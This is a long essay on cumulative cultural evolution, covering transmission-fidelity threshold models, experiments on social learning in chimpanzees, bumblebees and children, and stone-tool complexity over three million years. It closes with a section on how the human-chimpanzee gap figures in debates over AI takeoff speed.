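People who understand why a technique works might be able to repair a bad copy or work out missing steps. In a 2019 experiment, Derex and his colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without this understanding. Successive participants adjusted a wheel to make it go faster. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, the wheel became faster over several generations, but people gained no understanding of the physics.

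Suppose each person tries a few arbitrary changes to the wheel, and the next person starts from the fastest version so far. As long as some changes help, the wheel will speed up even if nobody knows why. But people must be able to tell which version was fastest and set it up again. Where the best version is harder to identify, understanding why a version works could be more valuable.

What people choose to pass on can matter as much as how accurately they pass it on. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, participants left messages for their successors in a fishing task. When the environment was stable, most messages simply said which bait to use. When it varied between generations, groups adapted by passing on which fish to aim for, but many people still recommended a bait, advice that had probably gone out of date and so would not have helped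 the next person even if copied perfectly. The researchers had expected performance to improve over six generations in both conditions, but it improved only in the stable one.

### Why a threshold would be hard to see

None of these experiments found a threshold. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such research, concludes that cumulative culture is more likely with teaching or language, as models predict. This supports only the prediction that better transmission helps. Morgan and colleagues describe continuous improvement from observation to speech, whereas the simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* has a sharp threshold.

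Most of the experiments varied the channel (looking, watching or talking) and not fidelity itself, so they were not designed to find a threshold. The share of usable flakes rises from 58% with watching to 72% with basic teaching, but nobody knows how far apart those two conditions are in fidelity. Recent large experiments also varied things other than fidelity. Yaman and colleagues (2025) varied whether people could use what they already knew about objects, and Saral and colleagues (2026) varied how appealing a bad solution looked.

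Experiments with short chains would not reveal a threshold even if researchers controlled fidelity perfectly. The table shows what Enquist and colleagues' model predicts for a large population in which everyone starts with the skill and each learner has two cultural parents. The figures come from the formula given earlier.

| Chance that one attempt to learn succeeds (p) | Skilled after 5 generations | After 10 generations | In the long run |
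|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 28% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 52% | 42% | 33% |
| 0.65 | 74% | 72% | 71% |

The threshold is at 0.5, but the results after five generations rise fairly evenly with p and show no break there. An experimenter would see a graded effect and might conclude that there was no threshold. The difference would still not be obvious after ten generations, which is about as long as most of these chains get. Finding graded effects and no threshold in the laboratory is therefore no reason to either accept or reject the models.

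A proper test would need a skill that people can lose and can't easily work out again, at least two cultural parents per learner, and dozens of generations. A computer could pass the information along, as it did for the baboons, and corrupt a known share of it each time. The experimenters could then raise the error rate in small steps and see whether the outcome changed suddenly. This would still test only the effect of fidelity, because the experimenters would be setting it.

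The culture that participants bring with them also affects the results. In Lucas and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of crafts made better containers. Before learning to knap, Morgan and colleagues' participants read about stone tools and spent five minutes handling flakes to learn what makes a good one. Even those who never saw a tutor knew that they had to hit the flint with the hammerstone. Their performance didn't decline along the chain, probably because they were relying on what they already knew or could work out. An ancestor without that knowledge might have performed much worse at first and gained more from watching than these students did.

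## Whether apes and other animals copy skills they could not invent

The threshold models explain the gap between humans and other apes by how accurately each copies. That explanation works only if apes copy techniques, and some researchers doubt that they do. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009), in *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, argued that each chimpanzee population's traditions are drawn from a "zone of latent solutions", the range of behaviour that any chimpanzee could work out for itself. In their view, chimpanzees mostly copy the results that others achieve and seldom the techniques.

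### Reinvention on cue

*The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) sets out a fuller version of the hypothesis, in which social learning matters a great deal but usually affects how common a technique is rather than what form it takes. In local enhancement, for example, a young chimpanzee spends time at a nut-cracking site because others do, but works out for itself how to crack the nuts.

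They compare this to a variation on the telephone game. In the usual game, players whisper a sentence down a line, and "The fox jumps over the fence" may end up as "chicken soup". In the variation, a helper who knows the sentence stands behind each player. The players pass on only a shoulder tap, which prompts the next helper to whisper the sentence. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence, although no player got it from another.

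In the second game, the sentence can't develop, because when a player thinks of a better one, the next player still gets only a tap and hears the old one. Anyone who judged transmission by similarity would still rate this game as more faithful.

An improved chimpanzee technique would fail to spread for the same reason as the better flakes in Boyd and Richerson's example. Suppose one nut-cracker in 200 would on its own find a better way to grip the hammer. Stronger cues might raise the share of chimpanzees that crack nuts from 60% to 90% without making the better grip more common among nut-crackers. The population could then be far above the threshold for keeping its traditions but still have no way to improve them.

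Chimpanzees at one site cracked nuts about 4,300 years ago with tools that worked the same way as modern ones. Tennie and his co-authors argue that copying errors should have changed the technique if chimpanzees had copied it from one another. They accept that this evidence is not conclusive, because some tasks have one best solution. For example, one type of bone tool has kept a similar form since Neanderthals used it. Cracking hard nuts with heavy stones may also leave little room for variation.

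Humans have a zone of latent solutions too. Children have invented some of the tool techniques that wild apes use without seeing a demonstration, and researchers have replicated this finding in other cultures. On this account, humans, unlike apes, can also acquire forms outside the zone, such as a particular dance or language.

### What naive animals can show

Researchers test whether a technique lies inside the zone by giving the materials to animals that have never seen anyone use them. If an animal produces the technique, copying is not necessary to learn it.

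This doesn't rule out that wild animals copy the technique. Many people could work out a simple knot by themselves but learned it from a parent. Tennie and his co-authors argue on grounds of simplicity that if reinvention explains what apes do, there is no reason to assume copying as well.

A better test varies what the animals see. In one experiment, chimpanzees could reach a peanut in an upright tube by spitting water into it until the peanut floated up. Some had watched a demonstrator spit, and others had seen someone pour in water from a bottle. Both groups spat at similar rates, so seeing the spitting apparently did not make chimpanzees more likely to do it than seeing the pouring. Other chimpanzees had already discovered spitting without any demonstration.

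Alex Thornton and Dieter Lukas object that one exceptional animal is poor evidence of what the rest of its species can do. Tennie and his co-authors reply that individual apes do not differ much and that cues from companions can help the less inventive ones. They call this assumption their "similarity gambit" and accept that further research could overturn it.

A test in which no animal succeeds is harder to interpret. The animals may need more time or may not want the food, and rare inventors are easy to miss. If each chimpanzee has a 1% chance of inventing a technique during the test, a group of 20 will contain no inventor 82% of the time, and a group of 66 will contain none 52% of the time.

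*Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes a study in which five chimpanzees, tested alone, invented only part of a way to modify a tool. They seemed unable to invent the full technique on their own. But some chimpanzees in a group with no trained demonstrator eventually discovered all of it.

Evidence is mixed on whether primates need to copy nut-cracking or can invent it themselves. Wild chimpanzees crack nuts mainly in West Africa, on one side of a river, which suggests a tradition that never spread across it. In 2006, however, researchers reported indirect evidence of nut-cracking in Cameroon, 1,700 km away. Several groups of captive primates that had probably never seen the technique have also invented it.

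On the other side, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Koops and colleagues with a wild chimpanzee community that did not crack nuts. The researchers supplied stones, whole nuts and already opened nuts. Over more than a year, about 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits, and none cracked a nut. Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted to eat the nuts.

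These results are compatible if chimpanzees can invent nut-cracking but rarely do, as Tennie and his co-authors believe. Social cues would then have to explain why the technique is common in some communities. If one chimpanzee in 100 would invent it alone and 80 in 100 use it in a nut-cracking community, the cues have to make success 80 times as likely. Reinvention differs less from rough copying the more information the cues have to supply.

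### Signs of copying in ape traditions

Andrew Whiten and others argue that apes do copy techniques. Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which animals can get the same food in two ways, such as poking a stick or lifting it. When a group learns from an animal that uses one method, its members tend to use that method too. Whiten and others reason that if each animal reinvented a solution for itself, the two methods should be about equally common.

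Defenders of the zone of latent solutions hypothesis reply that untaught animals usually discover both methods. Seeing which part of the device a companion touches could draw an animal to one method over the other. The experiments are therefore good evidence of social influence but weaker evidence that apes can copy a movement they would not have found on their own.

Observations in the wild avoid some of these problems. Researchers found that chimpanzee communities differ in the number and combination of steps they use to fish for termites, and inferred that the techniques involve both imitation and cumulative change. Chimpanzees have also taken up a companion's odd way of walking, or put grass in their ears after another did so. Grass in the ear has no obvious practical use, so it is hard to explain as several animals independently solving the same problem. But these observations lack controls,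 and putting grass in an ear is not difficult to invent.

### A puzzle box for three species

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of children aged three and four, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Sliding a door released a low-grade reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

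| | Number tested | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees without a trained demonstrator | 33 | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22 in one year, 18 in the next | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The researchers trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages. Their groupmates did little better than chimpanzees without a trained demonstrator.

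The children behaved differently from the other animals. They told each other what to do ("push that button there"), matched what they had just seen more often than not, and spontaneously gave away stickers 215 times. All 15 who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly matched others' actions. None of this was true of seven of the eight who solved nothing. Dean and his co-authors conclude that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together.

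The researchers also tested several other explanations. Stealing did not hold the chimpanzees back, and dominant animals did not monopolise the box. The chimpanzees did not settle for carrot either. They kept working the buttons and dials after solving the first stage, and some poked stalks through the smelling holes to get at the best food available.

The link between social behaviour and success is weaker evidence about causes, because a child who spent longer at the box would have had more chances both to solve it and to receive help. The children had also spent three or four years among people who talk, teach and share. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* interprets the proposal as saying that cumulative culture results from these abilities, but the experiment cannot show whether the abilities or cumulative culture came first in our ancestors.

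The result also does not clearly favour the zone of latent solutions over poor copying. One chimpanzee reached the last stage without a trained demonstrator, so the solution was not beyond all chimpanzees. If social cues readily prompt reinvention, more of its companions should have reached that stage too, as should more of the chimpanzees with trained demonstrators. The experiment suggests that chimpanzees are poor at passing on difficult solutions, whether through copying or reinvention, at least with this box.

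### Skills that no untrained animal found

In the strongest test, researchers first show that animals don't invent a skill, then check whether they can learn it from others. Apes have failed some tests of this kind. In one, gorillas, orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees all failed to learn to make a loop from bendable material and use it as a tool. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, researchers offered four chimpanzees at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia six kinds of social information, including full demonstrations by people, but the chimpanzees did not learn the skill.

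Van Leeuwen and his co-authors worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at the same sanctuary. They installed a kind of vending machine in each enclosure. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer return. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, despite many attempts. The machines stayed for another eight months with less monitoring, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

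The researchers then trained one female from each group over eight days and let the others watch. In 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill. Rachel solved the task after being nearby for nine successful attempts by others, while Renate was nearby for 406 and never solved it.

Chimpanzees who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. The researchers estimated from the order of learning that ten observations made a chimpanzee at least 5.6 times as quick to solve the task. This estimate is imprecise, and by itself it allows as few as 18.5% of the successes to be due to social learning, but the long period without any success makes such a low figure less plausible.

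The second phase introduced trained females, but it also changed the setup. The machine was attached to the mesh of the indoor building, and a person supplied the peanuts. Testing a third group with this setup but no trained female would have shown whether the setup made the task easier.

It is also unclear what the chimpanzees learned. The objection that human training can change how an ape learns applies only to the two demonstrators, not to the 14 chimpanzees that learned from them. A more serious possibility is that those 14 learned only that balls belong in the drawer and worked out the movements themselves. Van Leeuwen and his co-authors conclude that chimpanzees can copy know-how, but say further work must determine whether these ones did. Showing chimpanzees a ball dropping into an open drawer, with no animal handling it, would help to distinguish copying the movements from learning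 only where the ball goes, as the bottle did in the peanut experiment.

Either way, the skill spread from two chimpanzees to 16 in two months. Enquist and colleagues' persistence condition requires each skilled individual to pass a skill to more than one learner, and these chimpanzees seem to have met it, though under very favourable conditions. One of the trained females worked the machine 3,453 times, or about 44 times an hour. A wild inventor would be unlikely to give her companions so many chances to learn.

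The result also weakens the evidence from the failure with stone tools. If each of those four chimpanzees had the same 22% chance of learning, there would be a 37% chance that all four failed.

On the same day in March 2024, another team published a similar result for bumblebees. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. In an earlier study, bumblebees foraged for only about eight days on average, so this was a long test for them.

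Even the demonstrators learned only after the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. The researchers then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones, which never received that reward. Five of the 15 learned to open the box.

All five bees that succeeded had followed demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately succeeded. With so few bees, that pattern would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but it suggests how the successful bees learned. A bee that followed closely behind a squeezing demonstrator made the same movement and got sugar immediately afterwards. Bridges and her co-authors say that learning this way would not require imitation.

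So an animal can learn a skill it apparently could not invent, even if it is not good at copying actions. Tennie and his co-authors already allowed for one such case, in which animals show each other a well-hidden water source that none would find alone. The bee case extends the point from knowing a location to handling an object. Little may follow from this ability in bumblebees, though, because colonies in temperate regions last less than a year and the queens that start new ones may have had little chance to learn from experienced workers.

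### Pigeons that improve without copying know-how

Sasaki and Biro's pigeons found shorter routes when novices replaced experienced birds, which raises a different problem for the fidelity account. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* presents simulated birds that do the same with very simple abilities. Each bird knows roughly where home is, stays near its partner, remembers landmarks from earlier flights and avoids sharp turns. It cannot judge whether a route is good or communicate a better one.

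An experienced bird remembers a route that may bend well away from the direct line home. A novice has no such memory, so its headings vary around the direction of home. Because the two stay together, the novice follows the old route but pulls its partner slightly towards home. The novice memorises this straighter path, and when it later flies with another novice, the path becomes straighter again.

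Efficiency in the simulation is the direct distance divided by the distance flown. In the settings that produced the most improvement, efficiency rose by 0.091 per generation when novices replaced experienced birds, and hardly at all in fixed pairs or lone birds. The improvement nearly vanished if the birds were not attracted to each other, if they had no memory, or if later generations lost their sense of direction.

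In the threshold models, replacing skilled individuals with beginners puts a tradition at risk. Here the beginners cause the improvement, because they do not remember the detour. But this works only when beginners' errors lean towards a better solution, and a novice canoe-builder's errors do not lean towards a faster canoe.

The simulation shows that these abilities could be enough, but it does not show that real pigeons use only these. The settings that fit data from real flights differed from those that produced the most improvement, which suggests that the birds do something more complicated.

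### Open-ended instead of cumulative

Cases like these have led some researchers to look for other explanations of what makes human culture special. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures, with parents' other effects on their young, and with epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes work that don't alter the DNA sequence. They conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to human culture, so neither is likely to explain its success.

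*What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Japanese macaques may be another example. Bridges and her co-authors write that a young female called Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade, macaques were dipping potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging their own pools out of sight of thieves.

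On this proposal, animal cultures lack range, even though a tradition such as whale song can become more elaborate for centuries. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes animal cultures as affecting a few important behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures cover a huge and growing variety, from clothing to storytelling.

Accurate copying therefore need not lead to technology. A songbird, for example, may have a high p for songs and a very low one for anything else, so crossing the threshold for song would not give it tools.

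But open-endedness describes the difference more than it explains it. A general ability to copy unfamiliar techniques could explain how human culture spread into new activities, as could recombination or new goals. The proposal is therefore compatible with the zone of latent solutions hypothesis, which attributes the narrowness of ape culture to the lack of this copying ability.

### A difference of degree or of kind

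If chimpanzees can copy, even badly, forms that they could not invent, their copying differs from that of humans in degree. An increase in p, or more contact with skilled individuals, could then let them keep improvements they would otherwise lose, as the threshold models describe.

If chimpanzees cannot copy such forms at all, p is zero for every improvement outside their zone. More companions would not help, since any number of parents multiplied by zero is zero, and neither would stronger cues to reinvent. Our ancestors would first have needed a new capacity, and the models would apply only after it appeared.

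That capacity could have started out weak. With ten cultural parents, a new technique dies out if p is 0.05 and can persist if p is 0.12. The first copiers might therefore have had an ability that other apes lacked and still lost nearly everything they copied. This change of kind might have had no visible effect on culture until a small change of degree took them past the threshold.

In the early 2000s, Tomasello's team gave a broad set of cognitive tasks to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to The Conversation, the children did better only at social learning. This supports the view that the important difference between humans and other apes is narrow, but it does not show whether that difference is one of degree or of kind.

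The vending machine experiment is the best evidence so far that chimpanzees can socially acquire a skill they don't invent themselves, which favours a difference of degree between chimpanzees and humans. But it tested a fixed skill. Showing that chimpanzees could build on one another's techniques would require one of them to improve the method in a way the others would not find, and the others to learn the improved version.

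## Stone tools and the date of the first cumulative technology

Stone tools survive for millions of years, so archaeologists can use them to look for signs that our ancestors built on earlier techniques in this way. If hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) crossed a threshold for cumulative technology, the complexity of their tools should stay roughly constant for a long time and then keep rising. A single jump followed by another plateau would be weaker evidence, because toolkits in Kolodny and colleagues' models grow in bursts even when nobody's abilities change.

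### Flakes and handaxes

The oldest widespread stone tools belong to the Oldowan industry. Their makers hit one stone with another to break off sharp flakes, which they used for tasks such as cutting up carcasses. The earliest known examples are about 2.9 million years old, but archaeologists are unlikely to have found the first ones. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the dates of known sites to estimate that the Oldowan began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Flaked stones from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, about 3.3 million years old, would fall within that range.

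Handaxes appeared about 1.75 million years ago and are the best-known tools of the Acheulean industry. To make one, a knapper (someone who shapes stone by striking it) knocks a flake off one face of a cobble or large flake, then turns the stone over and strikes the scar to remove a flake from the other face. Repeating this around the edge produces a flat, pointed tool that fits in the hand.

Early handaxes were often thick, with crude edges. From about a million years ago, some makers thinned the stone by preparing the edge to take a heavy blow and then striking long, shallow flakes off the face. A badly placed blow could snap the tool in half. Emory University (2021) describes handaxes from about 500,000 years ago as symmetrical and teardrop-shaped, with finely thinned edges. Handaxes improved, but hominins were still making the same basic tool after more than a million years, or some 50,000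 generations.

### Why the handaxe lasted so long

Ceri Shipton attributes this stability to faithful transmission, by imitation or teaching. The best evidence is that the later tools are hard to make. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, experiments with people today suggest that many late Acheulean tools would be difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching. *Skill and efficiency in Acheulian giant core reduction* describes formal sequences, which knappers probably had to memorize, for striking large flakes from very big stones.

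But a technique can take a lot of practice without anyone copying it, and accurate copying alone would not keep a tool the same for a million years. If each maker copied the length of a 15 cm handaxe with a typical random error of only 1%, the errors would add up, as with the fishing spears. After 40,000 generations, the length would typically be off by a factor of about seven, making the handaxe 2 cm or more than a metre long. Something else must have kept the shape stable, such as the size of the hand or the job the tool had to do, so the handaxe's long stability is poor evidence of high-fidelity copying.

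Genes could help explain why groups too far apart to learn from one another made similar tools. Birds inherit tendencies that shape the nests they build, and Raymond Corbey and his colleagues proposed in 2016 that genes partly guided the making of handaxes too. But there is no direct genetic evidence for this, and the tools may have varied more than they seem to. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, argues that early technology looks uniform partly because archaeologists sort it into broad, poorly defined categories that hide differences between sites.

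Tennie and his colleagues think that hominins kept reinventing these tools because similar stone, hands and needs led them to similar solutions. An experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston gives this some support. They struck flakes from randomly chosen places where the stone would break well, with no plan for the final shape, and some of the results resembled handaxes. The rough shape can therefore arise by accident, but the experiment doesn't show that a hominin who needed a handaxe could reliably make one without having learned how. Random flaking also did not produce thinned handaxes.

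Claes Andersson argued in 2011 that culture was limited by what hominins could retain as well as by what they could invent. They may have found better techniques many times and lost them, because complex techniques are harder to pass on intact. In *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems*, he adds that a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the limit, since apelike culture may be about 10 million years old. Early culture may also have failed to accumulate because better transmission depended on abilities and practices that themselves required accumulated culture.

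A limit on retention would explain why tools did not become more elaborate, but not why hominins kept making handaxes instead of switching to other tools of equal complexity. Andersson's account therefore also needs a factor that favoured the handaxe, such as its usefulness.

### Whether the first toolmakers copied each other

Some researchers think that hominins were already copying know-how in the Oldowan. Paige cites an argument that local traditions of copying may best explain why tools about 2.6 million years old vary between sites at Gona in Ethiopia. Others cite experiments like Morgan and colleagues', in which teaching helped people make better flakes, but people may still be able to learn the skill without teaching.

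Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested whether people could work out how to knap without learning it from others. They gave 28 people, in individual four-hour sessions, a glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a granite block and a box containing a reward, with its door held shut by a rope. The experimenters never mentioned cutting or stone tools. In a questionnaire afterwards, 25 participants reported that they had never seen or tried knapping, although 22 of those had seen stone tools.

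All 25 participants began using knapping techniques, and 22 made a cutting tool and used it without further help. They first tried knapping after about 21 minutes on average. Two had never heard of stone tools, and both made a cutting tool in under 25 minutes. Together, the participants came up with all four techniques that archaeologists have proposed for early toolmakers: striking the glass against a fixed stone, hitting it while it rested on a hard surface, hitting it while holding it in the hand, and throwing.

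Snyder and colleagues conclude that early knapping did not require copying know-how. Their experiment is convincing evidence about modern adults, but weaker evidence about hominins with much smaller brains and no experience of modern tools. The participants also worked with glass hemispheres, which are easy to flake. Their flakes had shallower striking surfaces than Oldowan ones, and other experiments have found that beginners' flakes differ from those of skilled knappers. Snyder and colleagues suspect that practice alone could remove these differences, but they did not test this.

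Other primates provide some evidence about smaller brains. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues found in *Flake production* (2025) that capuchin monkeys in Brazil make sharp flakes by accident while cracking nuts, so hominins may have come across useful flakes before trying to make them. Snyder and colleagues also cite tests in which untrained orangutans used one of the four techniques, while chimpanzees did not make flakes spontaneously.

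Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. If hominins learned the skill by copying one another, the fidelity of transmission was above the threshold for the skill to persist. But the record would be equally continuous if individuals readily reinvented the skill.

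### Counting the steps

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when tools became too complex to explain without cumulative culture. They measured complexity by counting procedural units, the distinct steps in making a tool. A flake from Ethiopia, about 2.6 million years old, took three steps, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

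Paige's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the count, explains the method in detail. He checked published descriptions of 56 toolmaking sequences against a list of 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone, rotating it between blows or using a soft hammer. A codebook specified what evidence was enough to count each step.

To estimate what hominins could have done without cumulative culture, he applied the same method to chimpanzee tools and to Moore and Perston's random flaking. Cracking a nut takes two steps, using a hammer and an anvil. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo fish for termites with brush-tipped sticks, which take up to six steps to make and maintain, including splitting the stick and fraying the end. It is unclear whether any one stick goes through all six. The longest sequence from random flaking had five steps.

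Paige and Perreault's baseline also includes experiments with inexperienced human knappers and ranges from one to six steps. The table gives the ranges that Scientific American and Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reported for hominin tools.

| Period | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
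| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins probably relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, early in the Middle Pleistocene. This may have been before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, which is within the range given in Paige's thesis for modern humans before the end of the last ice age.

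The thesis had put the first tools above the baseline much earlier, at about 1.8 million years ago. A toolmaking sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda had seven steps by then, one more than the sequence for chimpanzees' termite sticks. The 2024 paper looked for tools significantly more complex than the baseline and found them only after 600,000 years ago. The date therefore depends heavily on how large a difference researchers require.

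### What the counts miss

Only 12 of the 56 sequences in Paige's thesis are older than about 770,000 years, although those 12 cover about 2.5 million years. Rare, complex tools are more likely to turn up in a larger sample. If one sequence in 20 had always been unusually complex, a sample of 12 would contain none of them 54% of the time, but a sample of 44, the number of younger sequences, would contain none only 10% of the time.

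Paige also estimated when the complexity of tools began to increase faster. His analysis gave a 90% chance that this happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. After he allowed for measurement error and the shortage of old sites, the range widened to almost the whole record, from 3.39 million years ago to the present.

The rise is better established than its date. The median sequence had 5 steps before about 800,000 years ago and 10 between then and the end of the last ice age. More sites make it easier to find an extreme case, but they don't by themselves raise the median.

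Hominins also worked with materials other than stone. Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that they could have made wooden structures, ropes or nets more than 600,000 years ago that left no trace. The earliest known wooden spears survived because they lay in waterlogged ground. Evidence of such lost objects could only move the estimated start of cumulative culture earlier.

Counting steps is a crude measure of complexity even for stone tools. Holding the stone in one hand counts as much as heating it to make it easier to flake. Paige's counts can also combine steps from separate toolmaking sequences at the same site, which may exaggerate how complex any one of them was. An improvement that shortens a technique would look like a loss of complexity.

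Other measures are based on how the steps depend on one another. Querbes and colleagues describe striking a flake as a task with four nested levels in the Oldowan and six in the late Acheulean, because the later knappers first had to prepare the surface they would strike. Neanderthals and others made Levallois tools by carefully shaping a stone before striking off a flake. Paige cites research that found more nesting in these tools than in the blades that came later, so by this measure complexity did not keep rising. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions the evidence that technology in general becomes more complex, some of which shows only that the number of inventions grew.

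Evidence that one technique developed from another would be more direct than a count. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel that toolmakers also used as sources of flakes. Researchers who worked on the site interpret such pieces as evidence of cumulative culture by the end of the Lower Palaeolithic, the period that includes the Oldowan and the Acheulean.

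### Whether the rise fits a threshold

The record's long stability followed by growth matches what the threshold models predict, but it can't show whether the change was abrupt. Paige's analysis assumed a single shift and grouped the tools into intervals of 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations. In the earlier growth equation, a population just past the threshold took roughly 17,000 years to double its repertoire. Even at that slow rate, the repertoire would grow about 55-fold within one interval.

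By comparison, the rise from 7 steps to 18 over hundreds of thousands of years looks slow. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one counts steps in a tool and the other counts traits in a culture. But the slow rise is consistent with a gradually rising limit on complexity, as in Andersson's model, at least as much as with runaway growth.

The rise also doesn't coincide with any single biological change. Brain size nearly tripled over the Lower Palaeolithic, according to Emory University, and much of that growth came before 600,000 years ago. Early reliance on tools for getting food may have led to changes in brains and lifespans that later made cumulative culture possible, according to Arizona State University. Early hominins' hands probably lacked the combination of strength and fine control that some later techniques require, so better hands could have made longer toolmaking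 sequences possible without any change in how hominins learned.

Social life may have changed at about the same time. There is consistent evidence of controlled fire, hearths and domestic spaces from the Middle Pleistocene. If groups gathered around hearths, young hominins may have spent more time with adults other than their mothers, which would have given them more cultural parents.

The same rise could have different causes under the earlier models. By Andersson's formula, raising the limit from 7 steps to 14 would require copying errors to fall from about 13% per step to 7%. In Henrich's model, if doubling the number of steps doubled α/β from 4 to 8, the number of people learning from one another would have to rise from 31 to about 1,670. More frequent invention could also have contributed by replacing lost techniques faster. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for hominins of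 that time.

If Snyder and colleagues are right about the Oldowan, the rise might mark the beginning of know-how copying rather than an improvement in it. Either change would produce tools that individuals could not invent on their own, so step counts can't distinguish them.

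## What the human threshold is taken to imply about AI

For more than two million years, the stone tools that archaeologists have counted took no more than seven steps to make. The toolmakers' descendants have since landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. Some writers treat this history as evidence about how fast AI could improve. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees differ only slightly in their biology.
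2. Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
3. A small improvement in a mind can therefore bring an enormous gain in power.
4. A small improvement in an AI system could therefore bring a similar jump.

Writers on AI call a sudden, large jump in capability a fast takeoff. A cultural threshold would explain how a slight biological difference between humans and chimpanzees could lead to a vast difference in power. But in the threshold models, that power comes from knowledge that a population accumulates, so the gap between the species doesn't measure how much more a slightly better mind can do. Anyone who cites human history as evidence for a fast takeoff therefore needs a separate reason to think that AI has a comparable threshold still to cross.

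The comparison also leaves out a long delay. Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the leap in knowledge and technology came between early humans and today's humans, not between chimpanzees and early humans. Early humans could presumably have learned modern science if someone had taught them. A comparison of humans and chimpanzees 100,000 years ago would therefore have given much weaker evidence that small improvements in a mind bring enormous power.

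### Returns on better brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution as evidence about the returns on improving a mind. He sees no sign in the record that each improvement to hominid brains took natural selection ten times as long as the one before. He reasons that if a process without foresight could keep improving brains at a steady pace, minds that redesign themselves should improve faster and faster.

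Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. He accepts that one can infer very little from this about how large the returns were.

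Culture may partly explain why extra thinking ability was so valuable in human evolution. If real brains grew because they could hold more knowledge learned from others, as in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, the evolutionary record is weak evidence about what a better brain could do alone. It may still be relevant to AI systems that learn from human writing, since they don't have to wait for a culture to develop.

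Yudkowsky discusses the cultural objection. He grants that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, and that whatever part of human success comes from numbers and writing can't also be due to the power of individual brains. But he doubts that anyone can divide the credit so neatly. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. This is a good reply to the claim that transmission alone explains human power, but it doesn't show how much individual minds had to improve before transmission could produce the rest of that power.

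### What natural selection was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano draws a different lesson from the same history. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds a very intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because other apes did not first develop technology slightly worse than that of humans.

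*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes Christiano's answer at length. He argues that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology or accumulating culture, so natural selection was not working on those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them may have been available all along. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more evenly.

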